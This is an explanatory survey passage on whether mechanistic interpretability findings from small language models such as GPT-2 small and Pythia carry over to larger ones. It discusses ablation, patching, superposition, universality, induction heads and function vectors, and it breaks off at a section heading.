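# Interpretability findings from small language models that did not hold in larger ones

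## Small models, large models and what it means for a finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) observes that most of the detailed results in language models come from small networks and narrow tasks. These networks are toy transformers built for research, GPT-2 small (a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), and Pythia models with up to about 410 million parameters. Commercial systems are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

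It therefore matters a good deal whether small-model findings also hold in models with more parameters. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if similar mechanisms form in every model, findings from small ones transfer to models nobody has examined, but if they do not, each model and each task needs its own large investigation.

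### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary".

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and in the standard design the update at layer ℓ is

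h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)), then h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′).

Because layers only add, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on this property. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, an analyst can split the model's output into separate contributions and ask where each came from.

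Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token so far, and the match between query and key sets how much weight each token gets. The head then takes the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors and adds it to the residual stream. In the test sentence, a head at the final "to" might put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy that name to the final position.

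An MLP layer works at one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. A neuron might be active whenever the text is French. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention usually routes and combines information, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

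After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

### The basic tools

Most experiments summarize the model's performance in a single number, commonly the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a plausible wrong one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type, which means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

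Ablation removes the output of a component (a head, an MLP layer or a neuron) to see what the model loses. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to 1 when a researcher ablates one head, that head mattered. There are several ways to ablate a component, and they can give different results. The crudest is to set its output to zero, since later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they instead substituted the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about who gave what to whom. The average can also mislead. Rai and colleagues point out that if a component's outputs lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, a value the component never produces. Some researchers therefore substitute the component's output from one other, randomly chosen input.

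Activation patching takes the replacement from a matched prompt and needs three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", stores the activations from both, and then repeats one run with a single component's activation swapped in from the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap determines what is tested. Inserting a France activation into the Italy run tests whether that component is sufficient to bring back "Paris", while inserting an Italy activation into the France run tests whether it is necessary for that answer. The choice of score also matters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly because it can detect components that make the right answer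 less likely.

Researchers use these tools to assemble circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Its faithfulness is the share of that behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left running. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. When they ablated everything else they were studying, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A circuit with a high score can still be incomplete. If a model contains two parallel copies of a mechanism, either copy alone will look faithful, and researchers can miss the other.

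### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This makes single neurons a less natural unit for explaining a model. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that stands for some property of the input.

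Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere because activating one also weakly affects the readings of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so the network gains more than it loses by storing extra features. High-dimensional spaces leave far more room for this, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

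A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector *h* as a much longer list *f(h)* in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the active entries:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how heavily activity counts against the network. If the method works, each entry corresponds to one recognisable feature, such as "this text is about breakfast". The researcher chooses the length of the list and the size of the penalty, so the features that come out depend partly on those choices.

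It is unclear whether superposition should decrease or increase as models grow. One working definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a feature as something that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron, which suggests that neurons in larger models more often represent a single feature. *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports the opposite hypothesis, that larger models represent more features and have worse superposition.

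### The models, and why the small ones came first

The simplest models studied are toy transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers with both attention and MLP layers. They started with the simplest possible models, intending to work upwards, and left out MLP layers partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

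GPT-2 came in four sizes, with 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters. OpenAI released them in stages from February 2019, smallest first, while it studied the potential for misuse. The smallest has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and 144 heads are few enough for one team to inspect individually.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues made the Pythia models for comparisons across size (*Pythia*, 2023). They trained eight sizes on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and then trained a second set of eight on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. For every model they published 154 checkpoints, or snapshots of the parameters during training: one at the start, ten over the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) after that. Later work added a 14-million-parameter model. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs,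 so five of the sizes now exist in ten versions that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data.

| Pythia model | Parameters outside the token embeddings | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Training tokens per parameter (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 730 |
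| 1.0B | 806M | 16 | 8 | 128 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 1.2B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 2.5B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 6.4B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 43 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 25 |

When researchers compare against larger models, they mostly use ones whose parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families.

Researchers start with small models largely for practical reasons. GPT-2 small has about 10,000 possible pairs of heads and Pythia-12B has about a million, so checking every pair for heads that work together takes about a hundred times as long, even if neurons are ignored. Small models also run on ordinary hardware. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, ran its models on either a laptop or a server. It used Pythia-14M to develop its procedure before moving to Pythia-410M, which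 did nearly as well on the task as the 12-billion-parameter model. There is also a scientific argument for starting small. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study in depth because they expect much of what they find to hold more widely. How well the comparison holds is an empirical question. Biologists have reason to expect a shared mechanism in two species because the species have common ancestors, whereas two separately trained language models share, at most, a design, a training objective and some of their text.

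### Five ways to be the same

"It did not generalise" can describe different outcomes. A component may be in a different place in the larger model, or appear at a different point in training. The larger model may solve the task with a different algorithm, or it may have the same mechanism but with that mechanism contributing little.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance as an architecture, a set of initial parameters and a training dataset. A finding always concerns one such instance, so any claim beyond it has to specify what is supposed to match. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence: functional, positional, developmental, relational and configurational. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, also by Trott, illustrates the problem with an invented example in which a researcher discovers a "noun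 phrase head" in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, which has six layers with four heads each. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", this head links "quick" and "brown" to "fox".

The claim that head 2 of layer 4 does this job cannot carry over to any other model, even one that differs only in its random seed. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 2 in one model need not correspond to head 2 in another.

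The functional claim is that some head in the other model does the same job, so ablating it also breaks the link between adjectives and noun. Trott considers this the minimum condition for calling two mechanisms the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Testing this claim requires an intervention. A head that always attends from nouns to their adjectives is a good candidate, but its attention pattern alone does not show that the model uses what the head copies.

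Layers have a meaningful order, unlike head numbers, so a claim about a layer's position can carry over to a larger model, in terms of either absolute or relative depth. Layer 4 of a 6-layer model could correspond to layer 4 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, or to layer 16, which is at the same relative depth. If only the position fails to carry over, little is lost, because the researcher has to search again but knows what to look for.

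On the developmental axis, the claim might be that noun phrase heads appear after about two billion training tokens in every model. Trott tested simple heads that attend to the previous token and found that small Pythia models agree much better on when such heads form than on where. On the relational axis, the claim might be that the noun phrase head always takes its input from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A change of algorithm would show up on this axis. For example, a larger model might attach adjectives to nouns just as reliably but mostly through its MLP layers, and a researcher who checked only the behaviour would never notice. The configurational axis concerns whether the head's parameters or activations have the same geometric arrangement in both models. It is the least explored of the five. Trott knew of no work on it even for induction heads, which copy repeated sequences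 and are among the best-studied components in the field.

None of the five axes directly captures the case where a mechanism is still present in the larger model but matters less. If ablating the noun phrase head destroys the behaviour in Pythia-14M but reduces a large model's logit difference by only 2%, the head meets the functional definition in both models, but an explanation that was nearly complete for the small model accounts for almost none of the large model's behaviour. This may be the most common situation in disputes about model size, and detecting it requires a quantitative measure, such as an ablation effect or a faithfulness score.

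Such numbers are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and often they do not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities and interventions in different papers. If one team finds a circuit by zeroing heads in GPT-2 and another fails to find it by patching in Llama, the models may differ, or the discrepancy may come only from the methods.

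### What else changes along with size

Even when the same method is used throughout, a comparison between a small and a large model rarely varies size alone. The Pythia suite comes closest, because its models share the same data, data order and tokenizer. But they also train on the same number of tokens, which gives the smallest model in the original suite about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. A difference between them could reflect how far training had progressed relative to capacity. The models' proportions also change with size. Pythia-1.0B has a third as many attention heads as Pythia-410M, so a circuit may occupy fewer heads in the larger model only because there are fewer heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, almost three quarters of the parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which leaves about 19 million for everything else.

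Models from different families differ in more than size. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different text and encode word order differently. Pythia also runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence. An MLP in GPT-2 can therefore use the output of the attention heads in its own layer. In Pythia, that output is available only from the next layer on, so a mechanism that needs an attention step followed by an MLP step takes more layers. Tokenizers matter whenever a mechanism copies or compares whole tokens, because a name that is one token in one model may be two in another. Researchers often exclude such names, which removes this problem from the test but means the results cover fewer names.

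The design of attention has also changed. GPT-2 and Pythia use multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so removing one set affects seven heads, whereas in Pythia it would affect only one. DeepSeek-V3 differs even more from GPT-2 and Pythia because it compresses keys and values and splits MLP layers into many "experts".

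Task difficulty is the hardest of these to hold constant, because a mechanism can be studied only on tasks the model can do. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested Pythia models on 493 simple facts. The 160-million-parameter model recalled 91 of them and the 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled 357, but only 84 were recalled by all three sizes tested. Testing each model on the facts it recalls gives the larger model harder questions, while testing them all on the shared 84 restricts the larger model to its easiest material, where it may work differently. Venkatesh ran both versions, and the results for Pythia differed considerably between them.

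The same study combines several of these differences in one comparison. It compares Pythia with Qwen2.5 to isolate the effect of attention design, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh worded their prompts differently in the fact-recall test. Venkatesh acknowledges the training differences and says that comparing matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention would settle the question.

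## Four views on how far small models represent large ones

Researchers who accept all of these difficulties still disagree about what to expect in a larger model. Some expect to find the same mechanisms, while others think size changes how a model solves a problem. The mechanisms may also carry over, and researchers may have looked for them in the wrong unit, the single neuron. Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its number of parameters.

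### The same mechanisms recur

The idea that networks share mechanisms comes from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of a network, that the connections between features form circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis. They supported it with their finding that four image networks of different designs all contained curve-detecting neurons.

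They called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons in different networks can respond to nearly the same images and still detect different things. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. A proper test would have to show that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them.

Olah and colleagues thought that what kind of research makes sense depends on how far universality holds. They asked readers to imagine that the cells of every species had completely different parts, in which case it might be pointless to study cells in general. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it is mostly false, they have to focus on a few models of particular social importance and "hope they stop changing every year". There may also be a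 middle case, in which only some lessons transfer.

*Zoom In* did not specifically address model size, so extending its claim from small models to large ones takes a further argument. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues offer one in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They found that Pythia models of different sizes tend to use the same algorithm for a task, though in different attention heads. They relate this to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often those skills are useful in the training text. All Pythia models are trained on the same text, so they should all learn the common skills early and at about the same point. If that is right, a large model should contain the small model's mechanisms along with others for rarer skills.

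If this view is right, a researcher who knows a circuit in a small model should find heads in a larger one that do the same jobs in the same sequence, though in different places and perhaps in greater numbers. Evidence against the view would be a larger model that did the task just as well without any such heads, or one that had them but lost little performance when researchers ablated them. Tigges and colleagues limit their claim to simple tasks that small models can do. They consider it quite possible that results would differ on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms.

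### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

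They tested both on toy models whose algorithm they could work out completely. The task was to combine two elements of a mathematical group. One such group consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single reordering *ab* that has the same effect as the two together. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to every element of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, and the networks turned out to use this fact. They look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and then score each possible answer *c*:

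ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), then score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When *c* is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, and no other matrix in the set has a higher trace.

Every network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, across seven groups and two architectures, used this algorithm. But most groups have several basic sets of matrices, and a network can use one or more of them. Networks that differed only in their random seed used different sets and different numbers of sets, and they did not reliably use the simplest ones. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality held and strong universality did not. Someone who understands one of these networks can predict the family of solutions the next one will use, but not the specific solution.

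These comparisons matter for studies of model size, although none of them was about size. If two networks of equal size can differ this much by chance, a researcher who compares one small model with one large model may mistake a difference caused by the random seed for an effect of scale.

Other researchers use the two terms differently. Barez and colleagues call universality weak if models share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong if their internal representations also approach one common form. They find more support for the weak version. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) say in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that their results challenge "strong versions of universality", meaning that the importance of a mechanism changes with model size. These are three separate claims, and evidence against one does not refute the other two.

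### Convergence among large models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. They make no claim about circuits. The name refers to Plato's cave. In this analogy, images and sentences are like shadows of one reality, which good models recover.

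Their definition of similarity does not require two networks to use the same neurons, or even vectors of the same length. For a network *f*, they measure how close it places two inputs by the inner product

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩.

Two networks are aligned if they place the same inputs close together. In their main test, Huh and colleagues list the *k* nearest neighbours of each input in each network and average the share of neighbours that appear on both lists.

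Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, a representation that has to serve many tasks must satisfy many constraints, so fewer representations will work. Second, if a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may settle on different approximations. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with size, which would keep a very large network from adopting a needlessly complicated solution.

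They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A network that learns there to tell whether two observations occurred close together ends up with a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. The value is the same whether the observations are pictures or words. The proof no longer holds if a caption leaves out part of what a picture shows, and real captions do.

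This hypothesis predicts that large models resemble one another, but it gives no reason to expect small models to resemble large ones, so it may support small-model research less than advocates of that research think. Huh and colleagues find it reasonable to suppose that a model with a million parameters detects a dog quite differently from a model with a billion. They adapt Tolstoy: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". If they are right, a finding from one large model is a better guide to another large model than a finding from GPT-2 small.

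Huh and colleagues also argue that demanding goals have few solutions, while Tigges and colleagues expect complex tasks to have many. Both could be right, because adding more tasks narrows the choice of a shared representation, but a single long task can often be split into steps in several ways.

Researchers disagree about how much models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what models converge to. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the trend with size disappeared from measures of overall geometry, although larger models still shared more nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues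 (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a trend when applied to the best match among many layers, so they regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

A more serious limitation for research on mechanisms is that two models can group the same facts together and still retrieve them by different steps. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which agreed mainly in the layers that process the input and much less in the computation that follows. Untrained models with random parameters were even more alike than trained ones, so part of the similarity must come from shared architecture. The hypothesis would be doubtful if, after correcting for this, large models with broad training agreed no more than small ones do. If they agreed on representations but differed in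 their circuits, the hypothesis would still stand but would be of little help to anyone studying circuits.

### Size changes the mechanism

Yin and Steinhardt studied two kinds of attention heads that might let a model learn from examples in its prompt. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, while function vector heads encode which task the examples demonstrate. They report that function vector heads become more important relative to induction heads as models grow.

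Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that a simple mechanism can be a stepping stone to a better one. On this view, the simple mechanism forms early because it is easy to learn and works reasonably well. The better mechanism takes longer to form, and may never form in a very small model, but once it exists it contributes most to the model's performance on the task. The simple mechanism may remain, but it no longer explains how the model does the task. Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with earlier work more to the choice of measure than to model size.

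Critics of toy-model research in the AI safety community go further and doubt that explaining how a network solves a toy task will help with the problems that matter. For a toy task such as addition modulo a prime number, a person can easily write down a solution, so a researcher can guess the network's mechanism and then confirm it. But people use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody knows how to write as a program, so nobody can make that guess.

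They also object to how researchers choose what to publish. A network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so if researchers search through them and present the few that seem coherent, some will seem so by chance. Researchers rarely explain why they chose a particular task, so the published tasks may be the ones that gave clean results. Even a subnetwork that does the task well is weak evidence, because researchers can "train" a network to perform a task just by deleting parameters.

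These objections are at least as much about which behaviours researchers select as about model size. Even if every published circuit is accurate, the collection could be unrepresentative because it covers the behaviour that was easiest to explain. Much of a large model's behaviour might come from many partial rules, each correct for only some inputs, in which case there would be no short algorithm to discover.

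The usual defence is that many sciences began with artificially simple cases and arrived at theories that held more widely. The critics partly accept this. They want exploratory work to continue, but they think it takes up too much of the total effort and would rather see researchers automate the search for mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues similarly conclude that if universality is false, the field should shift towards scalable, more automated methods that work directly on the models people care about.

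If this view is right, old mechanisms should lose influence as models grow, and new ones should appear. The clearest evidence against it would be a mechanism that accounts for the same share of a behaviour at every model size, on the same task and by the same measure. Researchers can test for this on tasks that small models can do. Small models have no mechanism to compare on tasks they cannot do, so the view is hard to refute for difficult abilities.

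### The neuron was the wrong unit

A finding about neurons may not hold in another model even if the mechanism is still there. Olah and colleagues describe a similar case within a single network. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, because the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still recover the feature, as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Someone who checked only single neurons would conclude that the network no longer represented cars.

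This is superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* later gave a theory of it. If models of different sizes pack their features into neurons differently, findings about neurons will not transfer even where findings about features would. Superposition also makes circuits harder to understand. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections to untangle. A simple algorithm could therefore look very complicated when drawn as connections between neurons.

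Barez and colleagues explain why the choice of unit depends on the part of the model. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so one can rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. There is therefore no general reason to expect a feature to occupy a particular coordinate there, let alone the same coordinate in another model.

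The proposed remedy is to compare features. Barez and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), among others, for evidence that sparse autoencoders find features that respond to one recognisable thing much more consistently than neurons do. Intervening on some of these features also changes the model's behaviour.

If the findings failed to hold because neurons were the wrong unit of analysis, then features from small and large models should match better than their neurons do, and circuits between features should look more alike. This view would be weaker if autoencoders trained the same way on both models found features that matched no better than the neurons did. If the features matched but the connections between them differed, the two models really would have different mechanisms.

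Researchers could use this view as an excuse, since they can blame almost any failed replication on the choice of unit. The evidence for superposition in language models is also indirect. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can produce readable features even without superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Some representations do not fit the picture of one feature per direction.

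### Architecture and training matter more than size

According to Venkatesh, the field usually assumes that larger models spread their computation over more components, with more redundancy, and so become harder to study. Venkatesh argues that attention design predicts this better than size does. The reasoning starts from the formula for one head under grouped-query attention:

headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g,

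where *g* is the group that head *i* belongs to and *d* is the length of its query and key vectors. All the heads in a group have to send everything they move through the same values, V_g. Venkatesh expects this bottleneck to concentrate a circuit in a few places, and reports that it does.

Engineers adopted the design to make models cheaper to run, and most large commercial models now use it or something similar. A current large model could therefore be easier to interpret than an older, much smaller one.

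If Venkatesh is right, a circuit's spread should change only a little in a larger model of the same family, but a lot with a different attention design. It would count against this view if circuits were equally concentrated in the matched-model comparison Venkatesh proposes, or if their spread changed steadily with size inside one family. Venkatesh's own results include a partial exception, because the circuit for recalling facts in Qwen2.5 reorganises above a certain size.

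Other findings fit the idea that size is only one influence among several. Chughtai and colleagues found that transformers consistently learned fewer sets of matrices than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function vectors may be stronger in models whose heads are wide relative to the model's size.

### Where the views conflict

These views are largely compatible. A large model could contain every mechanism of a small one but rely on some of them much less. It could store the mechanisms' inputs as overlapping directions, and its attention design could concentrate the mechanisms in a few heads. Olah and colleagues believed in both universality and features as directions. The convergence hypothesis also fits the claim that size changes mechanisms, since mechanisms might change as models get larger and then settle into similar forms.

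The four views conflict on three narrow points, and not every view takes a side on each. Yin and Steinhardt's argument contradicts universality if universality means that a mechanism is equally important at every model size. Venkatesh and the researchers who expect circuits to spread with size make opposite predictions about the same quantity. And if large models mostly run on partial rules, they have no clean algorithm for better features to reveal.

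| Disputed point | Mechanisms recur | Size changes the mechanism | The neuron was the wrong unit | Architecture and training matter more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm in small and large models? | Yes, in different heads | Often not, or the old one does little | Yes, when traced through features | Depends on design and training |
| Concentrated or spread out? | More components, same steps | Spread out | Spread over neurons, compact in features | Depends on attention design |
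| Neurons or features? | Either | No position | Features | No position |
| Clean algorithm or many partial rules? | Clean algorithm | Partial rules, at least on hard tasks | Clean algorithm between features | No position |
| Do large models contain things small ones lack? | Yes, added to the old mechanisms | Yes, and these can displace the old ones | Yes, additional features | No position |

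## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a large model usually answers "dry". In 2022, a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that most in-context learning comes from induction heads. The team had worked out how these heads operate in two-layer toy transformers, so the proposal implied that the same mechanism does the same job in far larger models.

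### How an induction head works

If a prompt reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next token, but it depends on another head in an earlier layer.

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends at every position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "sat" then holds the information that the current token is "sat" and the previous one was "cat".

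The induction head is in a later layer. At the final "cat", it compares a query representing "cat" with keys computed from the previous-token head's output. The best match is at "sat", because "cat" came just before it. The head attends there and copies "sat" to the end of the prompt, which raises the logit of "sat". The same rule, [A][B] … [A] → [B], works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. An ordinary one-layer model cannot follow this rule, because the induction head has to read the previous-token head's output.

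According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 may also use another mechanism. An earlier head attends from the second "cat" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This works only if the model adds positions to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does and Pythia does not. Heads in two models can therefore behave identically on repeated text but use different mechanisms.

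To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt give the model 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of English does not help to predict them. The induction score of a head *a* adds up the attention from each repeated token to the token that came next the first time:

S(a) = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to 50.

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the head's total attention, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

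The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right place but lowered that logit. Based on attention alone, these heads would count as induction heads.

### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism of induction heads from the parameters of a two-layer attention-only model. Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 models through training, including a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training in every ordinary model with more than one layer. In the same period, the models became much better at using context.

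They measured this by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it falls if earlier text makes later tokens easier to predict. The difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) before the induction heads formed and about 0.4 nats afterwards.

Olsson and colleagues had direct causal evidence only for small models. They ablated heads one at a time in models with up to six layers. In the attention-only models, almost all the loss difference came from induction heads. In the models with MLP layers, induction heads clearly contributed, but the team considered the evidence that they accounted for most of the difference only suggestive, because attention and MLP layers can produce an effect jointly.

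The team also changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's, with a trainable number α for each head:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job inside a single layer. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never did to any great extent, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

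For the series up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each model, so their evidence there was mainly timing and the similarity of the curves. They noted that a larger model has more heads, so other useful combinations of heads could form at the same time as induction heads and, above some size, might matter more.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head and also did more abstract work. One attended from a sentence in one language to the word that should come next in its translation. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line names a month or a colour and an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. These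 examples make it plausible that induction heads can match similar cases as well as identical ones, but they do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

Even in small models, a high induction score does not guarantee that a head matters. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Ablating the top head significantly reduced copying from context in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP layer at the same depth did more damage than ablating the head. However, ablating a single head can understate the importance of induction if other induction heads perform the same function.

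### Heads that encode the task

Literal copying cannot produce "dry" in the antonym example because the word is not in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. Hendel, Geva and Globerson found much the same mechanism at about the same time.

Todd and colleagues first run the model on many prompts with correct antonym pairs and average each head's output at the final token. Call this average ā. They then shuffle the answers within the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate a task and the model does much worse. Finally, they run the shuffled prompts again with ā in place of one head's own output, and record how much the probability of the right answer *y* rises:

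function vector score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − P(y | shuffled prompt).

The function vector heads are the heads with the highest average scores across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model makes the model do the task without any examples. Across six tasks, including antonyms and translation into French, it raised the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8% to 84%. These figures cover only questions that the models answer correctly when given ten examples. The vector had much less effect when added to late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer itself.

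Todd and colleagues found this mechanism in larger models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. It was not yet known whether small models had it too.

### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

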